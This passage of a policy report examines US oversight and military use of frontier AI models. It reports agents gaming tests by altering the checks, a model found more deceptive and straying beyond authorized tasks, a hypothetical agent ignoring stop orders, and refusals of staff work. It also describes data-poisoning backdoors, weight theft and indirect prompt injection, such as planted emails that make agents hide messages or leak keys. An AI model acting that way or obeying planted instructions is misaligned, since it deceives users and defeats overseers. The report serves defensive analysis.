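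It is unsettled whether they had that power. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, examines whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends its model a prompt and gets a reply. The weights never leave the company's servers, and the Commerce Department has previously advised that letting a customer use software over the internet does not by itself export the software. But a reply might contain technical information that the law controls, and giving such information to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. Lawfare considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face, unlike that of the supply-chain designation. The government did not have to defend the framework because the models returned.

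### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, two weeks after the letter, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. It had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities. It limited the launch at the government's request and told the government who the partners were. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI did not think such a process "should become the long-term default," according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026).

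On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The delay lasted 12 days, well within the period the order contemplates. The public does not know what the government tested in that time or whether OpenAI changed the model as a result.

The following week, two people told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which companies got early access to the latest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. Both statements appear in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews republished.

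### Rules that the public cannot read

The administration met its August 1 deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Officials reviewed it with company executives on August 4. The next day, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described the administration and the companies as working on secret safety measures while lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that would know the details.

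There is good reason to keep the tests themselves secret. If the NSA published its hacking test, developers could train models to do badly on it, and a foreign government could learn which weaknesses American officials worry about. But a tester can publish who must take part, how long the review lasts and who makes the decision without revealing the questions, as universities do with entrance exams.

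Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework on August 7 and then sued for it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the case from the group's side. In September the government produced 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who received copies, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework "very partly." Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, its legal basis, the list of trusted partners, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, the software-flaw clearinghouse that the order also created.

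On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records about its AI testing framework, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," dated July 31. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the group.

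The government invoked three exemptions to withhold the seven pages. They cover classified information, material that another statute keeps secret, and internal or privileged government communications. The third is the weakest if officials gave the finished document to half a dozen companies, because it would then no longer be internal. Classification is a stronger ground, but the government would still have to explain why every paragraph of a voluntary arrangement with private businesses is secret.

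### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October 2026 analysis for Lawfare, he asks which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's institute tested o1 alongside its American counterpart, so a ban on sharing would end a useful second evaluation.

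Conner's main argument, set out in August, was that no company could miss the implied threat after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and OpenAI then delayed its own launch until officials were satisfied. He accepts that action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he wants Congress to set the conditions for it. Writers with very different politics reached a similar conclusion. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) predicted "involuntary" preapproval when Trump signed the order, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors light regulation, told Fortune (2026) that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime."

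The administration responds that the order disclaims licensing, that participation is voluntary, and that nobody in the White House approves releases. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order mainly as a measure to defend American computers. The administration can also point out that the export letter rested on a separate legal power, that both delays were short, and that OpenAI agreed to a request.

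Even so, a company may feel unable to refuse. Executives told the Wall Street Journal that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if a safety problem emerged afterwards. A company planning to sell stock or win a defense contract has even more to lose. Conner's description therefore fits OpenAI's and Anthropic's experience in June fairly well, but it fits the makers of open-weight models poorly because the framework reportedly exempts them.

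The case for calling the current system licensing is less certain than the case about June. Both main examples predate the framework's completion, when the administration had no rules, so they don't show how it applies the current ones. "Voluntary" would be a reasonable word if the administration has since reviewed several models within 30 days and let developers ignore its advice, but not if developers wait for a call from the White House before every launch. The withheld records might help settle this, but the companies' correspondence with officials would probably be better evidence.

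Developers of covered models may now have some of the burden of licensing without the protections of a formal license, which would come with published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and a way to appeal.

### Dangerous for the public, or fit for the military?

Even a perfect pre-release test of hacking ability would not show whether a model is fit for military work. The danger to the public depends largely on what the worst user could do with a model, while fitness for a military task depends on how often the model fails an honest user and whether that user would notice. A model that cannot hack would pass the test easily but might still confuse two villages with similar names. Conversely, the hacking ability that made officials nervous about Mythos is presumably the reason the NSA reportedly deployed it.

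Grok might fall below the framework's reported threshold for government review, yet Maven's users have access to it. The Pentagon is supposed to catch unsuitable models with its own acceptance tests, but it has published no scores from them.

A hacking test could miss problems with a model's alignment. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. In an agent with access to military files, those faults could matter more than any skill at breaking into servers. OpenAI deserves some credit for stopping the release because of its own tests, but a company can also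 relax its own standards.

In early December 2026 Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its independent safety tests. The table gives the tracker's figures for how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios. East Money, a Chinese financial news site, also covered these figures that month. An agent cheats if, for example, it is supposed to repair a program and instead alters the test that checks the repair.

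| Commercial model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The Pentagon buys from three of these four developers and has excluded the fourth. Google's two models differ more from each other than most of the companies do, so approval of a supplier is weak evidence about the next model it delivers. Small, fast models such as Flash also appeal to a department short of computing power, but they save none if they do not do the task honestly.

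Gray Swan tested commercial models, not the military versions. ChatGPT Mil or Grok for Government may have different training, instructions and tools, and could do better or worse. The scenarios also gave agents opportunities to cheat, so the results don't imply that Grok would cheat on half of all travel forms. But they do show that models sold for similar work can differ by a factor of more than 70 in how often they cheat, and a user may not notice the cheating.

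The Pentagon could have an outside tester run the same scenarios on the military versions, with the tools and permissions that staff give those versions. It might reasonably keep the details secret to avoid helping an enemy, but it could still show the rates to the officers choosing between ChatGPT and Grok, who have so far heard mainly that Grok is faster.

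## How could an adversary attack or exploit these systems?

An adversary can attack a model running on a Pentagon network without breaking into the network. It can plant material in the developer's training data, steal the developer's copy of the weights, or hide instructions in a document that military staff later give the model. An adversary who gets inside the network can also misuse the tools connected to the model or an authorized user's account. No government or company appears to have publicly confirmed such an attack on a commercial model in military use. The best evidence comes from experiments on commercial versions and from attacks on businesses.

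### The training data

Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker adds material to that text to change how the model later behaves. The attacker often wants a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in the prompt. The model otherwise behaves normally, so it can pass every acceptance test that doesn't contain the trigger. For example, a hostile navy might want a model to omit certain ships from its summaries whenever a code word appears in that navy's own messages.

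Earlier studies assumed that a poisoner would control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which becomes impractical as the data grow. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones got proportionally more text, up to 260 billion words and word fragments. Scattered through the text were 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each had ordinary writing, then the trigger, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

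The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the attacker had needed 0.1%, they would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of the same length.

This result does not prove that 250 documents would compromise the model inside Maven. Frontier models have far more than 13 billion weights, and the number of documents needed may not stay constant beyond the sizes tested. Gibberish is also easy to teach and notice. A backdoor that hides one class of ship while leaving the rest of a summary correct may take many more examples. The attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters and get the trigger into the military's prompts years later.

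The experiment also stopped before the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and that training might remove a backdoor. In a related test, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Other researchers have reported conflicting results on whether backdoors survive later training.

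The danger may be greater when a contractor fine-tunes a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The same team fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. A contractor's employee who can add a few hundred examples to a private data set faces fewer obstacles than a stranger publishing on the web.

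Developers can filter their training data, record where it came from, and search the finished model for backdoor triggers. They have an advantage because the attacker must choose the poison before the defender inspects the data. The Pentagon usually doesn't have the training data, so it depends on the developer to do this. It could give the same reports to two companies' models and investigate when their summaries differ, but that would miss a backdoor that both models learned from the same public web pages. Testing for backdoors would also help against a supplier that sabotaged its own model, as the government said Anthropic might.

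### The weights

A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying for its training and can train away its refusals. The theft alone could expose the Pentagon's prompts or files only if someone had trained the model on them. The thief could also test attacks on the stolen copy millions of times without anyone noticing, then use the most effective ones against the military's copy.

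Emil Michael told an audience in June 2026 that he was worried about the "cyber weapons" AI companies were releasing, and named Anthropic's Mythos as an example. He said the companies must be "careful and thoughtful" (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). If Mythos is a weapon, the security of Anthropic's servers is a military matter, even though the Pentagon has excluded the company. An adversary can practice on an open-weight model without stealing it, as soon as its developer publishes it.

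The best-known scale for judging this kind of security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo and colleagues. They identified 38 ways to steal weights and described five levels of protection, each defined by the attacker it could probably stop:

| RAND security level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Skilled professionals making a modest effort |
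| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

RAND thought that stopping the most capable attackers would take significantly more investment over several years.

The laboratories have since adopted their own standards. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced protections aimed mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers. The protections did not cover state programs that target the company specifically or sophisticated insiders, so the standard was close to level 3 but fell short of it on insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended level 2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could speed up AI research. These documents describe the companies' goals, and their defenses have presumably improved since. But no laboratory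 appears to have published an outside assessment that places it at level 4 or 5, the levels that matter most for a model that a foreign intelligence service wants.

Theft is also hard to measure. Researchers can count how often an agent falls for a trick, but they can't count thefts that nobody discovered.

The main defenses against theft of a model's weights are to keep few copies, let few people access them and limit how fast data can leave the servers. The speed limit works because a frontier model's weights are so large. If the file were one terabyte and a thief could send out only one gigabyte a day unnoticed, stealing it would take almost three years. Supplying the military adds copies on the hosts' servers, giving thieves more targets, though a server on a classified network is much harder to copy from remotely.

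### The documents a model reads

A language model receives its user's request and the document it is working on as one stream of text. It has learned to treat them differently, but nothing in its structure guarantees that it will. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions into the document, hoping the model will follow them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection when the instructions arrive through an email, file or web page instead of the user's own prompt. NIST calls it agent hijacking when the target is an agent.

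The military is unusually exposed to malicious instructions planted in text because its intelligence staff deliberately collect what adversaries write. An adversary that expects the United States to intercept its emails can put instructions for an AI agent in them. If this works, an agent summarizing the emails might leave out a military unit, describe a planned attack as an exercise, or send the user's files elsewhere.

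A user may never notice that an agent has been attacked. In one scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email tells the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The user gets a tidy summary and misses the deadline. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) found that an attack stays hidden when the agent returns to the user's task after following the attacker's instruction, and that attackers can write instructions to produce this result.

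Criminals have started to try such attacks. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agent Attacks in Q4 2025 Signal New Risks for 2026* reports that researchers saw attempts in late 2025 to extract confidential data from document stores connected to agents. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that would have let an attacker extract data without the victim clicking on anything.

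### How often prompt injection works

In a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues analyzed the results with help from CAISI. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it in its final answer. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model.

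*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used longer tasks in which agents ran commands, edited files and installed software. It tested 56 prepared attacks on 19 models, many of them small or old. One attack used a comment in a program to tell the agent to upload a private login key. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) covers a more recent model. Gray Swan ran a fixed set of 1,804 attacks against it, then an automated attacker that had practiced against earlier Claude models on the same 40 coding scenarios.

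| Test | Models | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues' competition | 13 frontier models from 2025 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Nguyen and colleagues' long tasks | 19 models | 3.2% to 41.9%, with a mean of 19.6% |
| Anthropic, fixed attacks | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% |
| Anthropic, stronger automated attacker | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87%, or 12.80% with injection detectors |

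The same model therefore fails one attempt in a thousand against one attacker and more than half against another. CAISI's predecessor found a similar gap in early 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted most known attacks, but new ones raised the attackers' success rate from 11% to 81%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. A low score on a fixed test mostly shows that a model can handle attacks its developer may already have seen.

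The high figures overstate the danger in another way. Gray Swan's automated attacker trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, and the competitors could read the conversation they were attacking. A foreign intelligence service would rarely know what an American analyst has asked an agent to do. But it could hire better attackers than a $40,000 prize attracts and spend years on the problem.

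An adversary could also practice on commercial models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way around. An adversary who can't reach the Pentagon's copy of Grok or ChatGPT can therefore rent the most resistant model on the market, find an attack that works, and expect a fair chance of success on other models.

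The best recent figure for a current Pentagon supplier comes from OpenAI, which reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross. Indirect injections, the kind that arrive in a document, therefore succeeded almost 3% of the time. Anthropic reports that in a Gray Swan test using fixed attacks, most rival models failed at least once in 15 attempts between 24% and 53% of the time, compared with 1.0% for Fable 5.1, though Anthropic chose which results to publish. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security, includes successful attacks on frontier models from every provider.

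Scoring mistakes can also distort these numbers. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a scoring program that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, regardless of what the agent did with it. The program reported a success rate of 21.7%, but the true rate was 1.2%. Anyone using these scores to choose a military supplier would need to see how the tester counted successful attacks.

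### Defenses against prompt injection

Developers train models to ignore instructions in documents, and they add detectors that inspect each document before the model acts on it. In Anthropic's test, detectors cut the stronger attacker's success rate by more than three quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Nguyen and colleagues found that filters built for chatbots helped little. Adding firm instructions to the agent's prompt worked better, reducing the attacks' success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on a difficult subset of the tests, but some models then did worse at their legitimate work.

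Safeguards can also interfere with each other. A filter meant to stop hackers from misusing Fable 5.1 made the model's users easier to attack. The filter passes dangerous hacking requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which produced all of the stronger attacker's successes. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable answered itself led to a successful attack.

This makes it hard to apply commercial results to the military. A military version without the hacking filter might avoid this problem. But removing the detectors would also remove their protection, and the monitoring software in Claude Gov can only record a risk score. The Pentagon would have to test the exact combination of model, filters and tools that its staff use.

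### One success among 500 documents

Planted instructions that rarely work individually can still be likely to succeed when an agent reads many of them. For example, an adversary might plant instructions in 500 documents, each with a 1% chance of working. If an agent reads all 500 and the documents succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%.

Independence means that one document's failure gives no information about whether the next will fail. The documents would not be independent if all 500 contained the same sentence and the model always ignored it. In the extreme case, where all the documents succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one success stays at 1%. An attacker can get closer to 99% by varying the wording.

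In Anthropic's tests, a single attack from the fixed set worked against Claude Opus 5 0.4% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts worked 4.8% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be 5.8%. This suggests that the attempts were somewhat related, but that repetition still helped the attacker almost as much as it would have if they were independent. The same may not hold for 500 attempts.

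Repetition also helps the defender. Under the same assumption, a detector that flags only one in 20 planted documents would almost certainly flag at least one of the 500, and staff could then check the whole batch. But false alarms make this difficult. If the 500 are mixed with 50,000 harmless documents and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, staff will get about 25 real warnings and 500 false ones.

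### The connected tools

The harm from a successful injection depends on what the agent can do. If the agent that read the 500 documents can only write a summary, the attacker can only make that summary misleading. If it can also send email, the attacker may get the files, and if it can change a database, planners may later work from false records. The chance that an instruction works is still about 99% in all three cases.

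The safest design gives an agent only the tools its task requires. For example, an agent that reads foreign documents might be unable to send, delete or change anything. It could fill in a fixed form with dates, places and quantities, and a second agent with more access would see only that form. An attacker could still get a false date into the form but would find it very hard to fit in instructions for the second agent. The software can also require a person to approve actions that are hard to reverse, but people who approve 200 requests a day stop reading them.

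Software can also check each action before the agent takes it. Anthropic combined such a check with its injection detectors and tested agents that use a web browser. On Fable 5.1, 2.64% of injection attempts succeeded without these safeguards, and none of about 1,100 succeeded with them. That result is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to roughly 0.3%, and the attacks were written for an older model.

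Tight limits also make an agent less useful. The official who does in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours at work wanted agents that could access an email inbox, which is where strangers can most easily leave instructions for an agent. The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* reports that CAISI has acknowledged that security concerns about agents in government "hinder adoption today," and attributes part of the delay to a risk-averse culture. A sensible compromise would be to start with agents that can read the inbox and prepare drafts but leave sending to the user.

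### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (The Record, November 2026). Binance published its account of the attack on November 3. Before taking the money, the hackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

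The theft relied on sham interviews and tampered software, which are much older than AI agents. Ori Segal, a security executive, made this point in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. In his view, the only novelty was that the victim had an AI tool for the hackers to take over. Blaming AI for the theft is therefore too simple, though the headline of *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) blames staff who let AI write their code.

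An intruder can use a company's internal AI tool as an employee would. The tool may already have permission to search the company's documents and run commands, and it can explain an unfamiliar system in minutes. The Pentagon is similarly vulnerable through its suppliers, whose engineers apply for jobs, install developer tools and use AI assistants like engineers elsewhere. An attacker who takes over the AI assistant of an engineer working on military software may be able to alter the software before it reaches a classified network.

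After the theft, Binance rebuilt its systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). Short-lived credentials, separate permissions for each AI tool and a second person's approval for large transfers could have limited the loss, whichever route the hackers took. The military equivalent of that second approval is to have a second officer approve the change before an agent alters a target file.

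### The users

Military staff need both a security clearance and a work-related reason to see classified information. The government calls this second requirement a need to know. An officer with a top-secret clearance who plans fuel deliveries in the Pacific has no need to know the names of informants in Europe. A shared model can give people information they have no need to know, even if no one intends it.

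Secrets are most likely to leak through search. Suppose a fuel planner asks an agent why demand at one port will rise in March. If the agent searches with its own broad permissions, it may find the plan for a secret operation and reply that a submarine is due. The question was reasonable and the answer correct, but the planner should not have access to that information. Making the agent search with the planner's permissions would prevent this leak, because the agent could not retrieve the plan.

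Training a model on secret documents creates a harder problem, because anyone who can use the model might be able to extract the secrets. A file server can check whether a user is allowed to see a file before opening it, but a model's weights have no such controls on individual facts. Training the model to withhold secrets would help only until someone found a prompt that got around the training. Leaving secrets out of the weights and letting the model look them up is much safer, as is keeping a separate copy of the model for each group of people with access to the same secrets. Separate copies need more computing power, which the department is already short of.

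A deliberate insider is more dangerous than a curious planner. Jack Teixeira, a young computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted hundreds of pages of classified material in online chat groups before his arrest in 2023. He had to find the documents himself. An agent that could search everything he had access to could have given him a list of the most important files on Ukraine within minutes. But it would also have recorded his request, and software could have alerted a supervisor that a computer specialist was asking about the war. Those records would need protection too, because a commander's questions can reveal a plan as clearly as the plan itself.

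The Pentagon has apparently published no measurements of leaks between users. It could measure them with little effort by planting harmless invented facts in restricted files and asking staff without access to try to extract them from the model. If anyone succeeded, the invented fact would show which file had leaked.

### What a classified network changes

A classified network blocks most connections to the outside, which stops some attacks completely and has no effect on others.

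| What the attacker reaches | What isolation removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Nothing, because training happens before delivery | Backdoors and other flaws already in the model |
| Weights | Most remote theft from the military's own servers | Theft from the developer, or by an insider |
| Documents | Live websites and email from strangers | Intercepted messages, captured files and copied web pages |
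| Tools | Sending stolen files directly to an outside address | False summaries, altered records and misuse of other systems on the network |
| Users | Outsiders logging in from the internet | Insiders, and leaks between authorized users |

Network isolation is most useful against an attacker who wants to steal information. A hidden instruction may cause an agent to try to send a file to a foreign server, but the network has no outside connection to carry it. Isolation is less useful against an attacker who wants to mislead a commander, because that attacker only needs a false summary to appear on an American screen. The adversary can then judge whether the attack worked by watching what American forces do next.

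The barrier is also incomplete, since staff have to bring in software, intelligence and new models. In 2010, William Lynn, then the deputy defense secretary, disclosed that malicious code from an infected flash drive had spread across classified and unclassified networks at US Central Command in 2008. The military has since tightened its rules on such drives, and it scans incoming files for malicious code. But a prompt injection can be an ordinary English sentence, which those scans aren't designed to detect.

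The Pentagon could put harmless instructions in a few hundred documents during an exercise, then count how many its AI agents follow, how many its detectors flag and how many officers spot the altered summaries. It should hire attackers who can change their methods between rounds.

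## What changes when one government buys, tests and restricts the same models?

The US government buys frontier models for its military, tests some of them before release and can restrict their sale. Several of these roles overlap at the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks, helps protect American ones and decides which new models qualify for early government review. Its director answers to Hegseth, who excluded Anthropic. Combining these roles can help the government find and fix weaknesses sooner, but it gives officials reasons to skew test results and companies reasons to withhold information.

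### The case for combining the jobs

Some tests require secret information that only a government has. A private laboratory can check a model's explanation of a published chemical reaction, but not its answer about a secret weapon design. The NSA also knows which software flaws foreign spies already use, so it can judge whether a new model would give them anything they lack.

Early access also lets the government repair its own systems. Anthropic's Mythos found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive US government systems during an exercise with intelligence agencies, according to an Associated Press report relayed in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic's Mythos Finds Critical Flaws in Classified US Systems*. Lawfare likens this head start to an "adaptation buffer," the time between when a dangerous ability is first demonstrated and when it spreads widely. The buffer may be short,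 because the best open models are less than a year behind the frontier, according to Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*. The head start also delays the model's benefits for everyone else.

A customer can learn things that a tester misses. Evaluators may spend a few weeks giving a model tasks they prepared in advance, while thousands of staff may use it for a year on messy files and under time pressure. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, ran into Claude's refusals in their work. If testers hear about such problems, they can add similar questions to the next evaluation.

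Expertise is also scarce. CAISI has roughly 30 staff, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Few people have both a top-secret clearance and experience testing frontier models, so separate offices would have to compete for them.

### What is known about the government's use of Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, 2026, as part of Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to the model for defensive security work. The Pentagon's designation of the company under the 2018 supply-chain law was in force at the time.

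The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated several facts about Mythos as undisputed. Anthropic briefed senior officials at multiple agencies before offering the model outside the company, and later gave government partners access. It also committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers. On April 17, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) identifies them as Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary.

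The NSA's use of Mythos is known only from the press. Two unnamed sources told Axios about it in April, and one of them said other parts of the Defense Department were using the model too. Reuters could not immediately verify this (Reuters, *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). When the court mentioned deployment by the NSA and NASA, it said only that news reports had indicated it.

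Officials later told Bloomberg that the NSA was testing Mythos on Microsoft's software but did not disclose which flaws it had found, according to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. In June the Financial Times cited anonymous sources saying that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the agency, according to Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026). The NSA probably does use Mythos, since several news organizations have reported it, but the evidence about NASA is weaker.

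It is less clear whether the NSA has attacked anyone with the model's help. The agency first used the model on its own systems, then on Microsoft's, and then began to explore offensive operations, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026), which summarizes a Financial Times story. Semafor reported that the NSA was apparently already using Mythos for offensive purposes. This might not break Anthropic's rules, since its military terms allowed such operations, but it would go beyond the defensive purpose the company announced.

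### Inconsistency, or different risks?

Judge Lin took the government's interest in Mythos as a sign that it did not fear sabotage by Anthropic. The government gave her no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk. A sabotaged model that looks for flaws could do serious damage by skipping the ones an enemy planned to use.

The government could reasonably have argued that the Pentagon can ban Claude from operations and still let the NSA try Mythos in a laboratory, because the risk depends on the job. If an NSA analyst runs Mythos on a copy of an email program in an isolated laboratory, engineers can check which of the reported flaws are real. If Mythos refuses the task or misses a flaw, the analyst can run another company's model on the same program the next day. An officer who relies on Claude during a missile attack may have no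 time to try another model.

This explanation fits the April reports better than the June ones. Breaking into an enemy's network is an operation too, and a model's refusal halfway through could expose it. If Anthropic's engineers were helping the NSA on site, they probably saw more of its work than the company ever saw of the Pentagon's work with Claude Gov. The department's March memo also ordered Anthropic's products removed from all systems and networks, not only the ones that troops use in combat.

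Officials may also have disagreed. Axios reported that some defense officials still distrusted Anthropic, while others in the administration wanted the fight to end so they could use its tools. Such disagreement would explain the government's behavior, but it wouldn't make the designation more convincing as a security judgment.

### Favors and grudges

An agency that depends on a model has a reason to test it leniently. The Pentagon has spent months moving its classified work to ChatGPT and Grok, so a finding that either was unsafe would be very inconvenient. The NSA could be biased toward restricting a model, because if it hacks with Mythos, it gains when foreign governments cannot use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. The White House opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds, according to CEPA's *What's the Best Way to Defend Against AI Hacking?*. Keeping the model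 from criminals justifies that position, but an agency that benefits from the restriction is a poor judge of how long it should last.

In June, the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to withdraw two models, raising suspicion of a grudge. Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) noted that some had questioned whether the company's feud with the Pentagon played a role, and that the administration's allies denied it. Rasser recalls that Emil Michael had called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex" on social media. But the letter came from a different department, and a complaint from Amazon reportedly set off the process. Amazon's researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent about it.

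Amazon had mixed interests, since it competes with Anthropic, has invested billions of dollars in it and supplies the Pentagon. The evidence of retaliation is weak, but the government has published no technical finding that would help rule it out. Rasser objects that one company's private report led to a worldwide shutdown without any known independent check, which would be a fault in the process even if Amazon was right.

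A customer has a good reason to test honestly, because its own staff suffer when a model fails. With several suppliers, it can also reject one and use another. These incentives work well for faults that hurt the user, such as invented facts in an intelligence summary, but badly for dangers to other people, because a model that helps criminals break into hospitals may still serve the Pentagon well.

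### What suppliers may keep to themselves

Suppose a developer finds that its agent ignores an order to stop once in every 2,000 runs. CAISI ought to hear about this. But if the Pentagon's buyers hear about it too, the developer may lose a contract to a rival that never ran the test. Companies might respond by testing less or describing the results vaguely. In August, Tucker reported, companies were already proposing ways to keep federal contracts flowing while they worked with the White House on safety measures.

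The government could require disclosure. The America First Policy Institute proposes requiring it for any system that reaches a state-of-the-art level on the government's classified benchmarks, whatever its stage of development. This would help with models that a company uses only internally, but less with the agent that ignores one order in 2,000, because officials can't demand a result they have no reason to suspect exists.

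A civilian office could collect reports of AI faults and remove the suppliers' names before passing on the lessons, as NASA has done since 1976 with pilots' reports of their mistakes. NASA collects those reports because pilots are reluctant to send them to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licenses. Anonymity would be harder to preserve among four suppliers than among thousands of pilots, though.

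### Repair the flaw or keep it?

If the NSA tells Microsoft about a flaw in Windows, Microsoft can fix it for everyone, including the NSA's targets. If the agency stays silent, it can use the flaw, but so can anyone else who finds it. The NSA once built a hacking tool called EternalBlue that exploited a Windows flaw, and then lost control of the tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue against unpatched computers and disrupted hospitals across Britain.

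Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, expects Mythos to cause "a real equity conversation," as she told Defense One (2026). Her reason is that a flaw in an enemy's network may exist in an American one too. "Equity" here means an agency's stake in the decision. The government weighs these stakes in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under rules set out in the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). The policy favors disclosure unless the government can show an overriding interest in using the flaw. It works as follows:

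1. An agency that learns of a new flaw reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. Any agency with a stake has five business days to agree or object.
3. If the agencies cannot settle a disagreement, a board of defense, intelligence and civilian officials decides.
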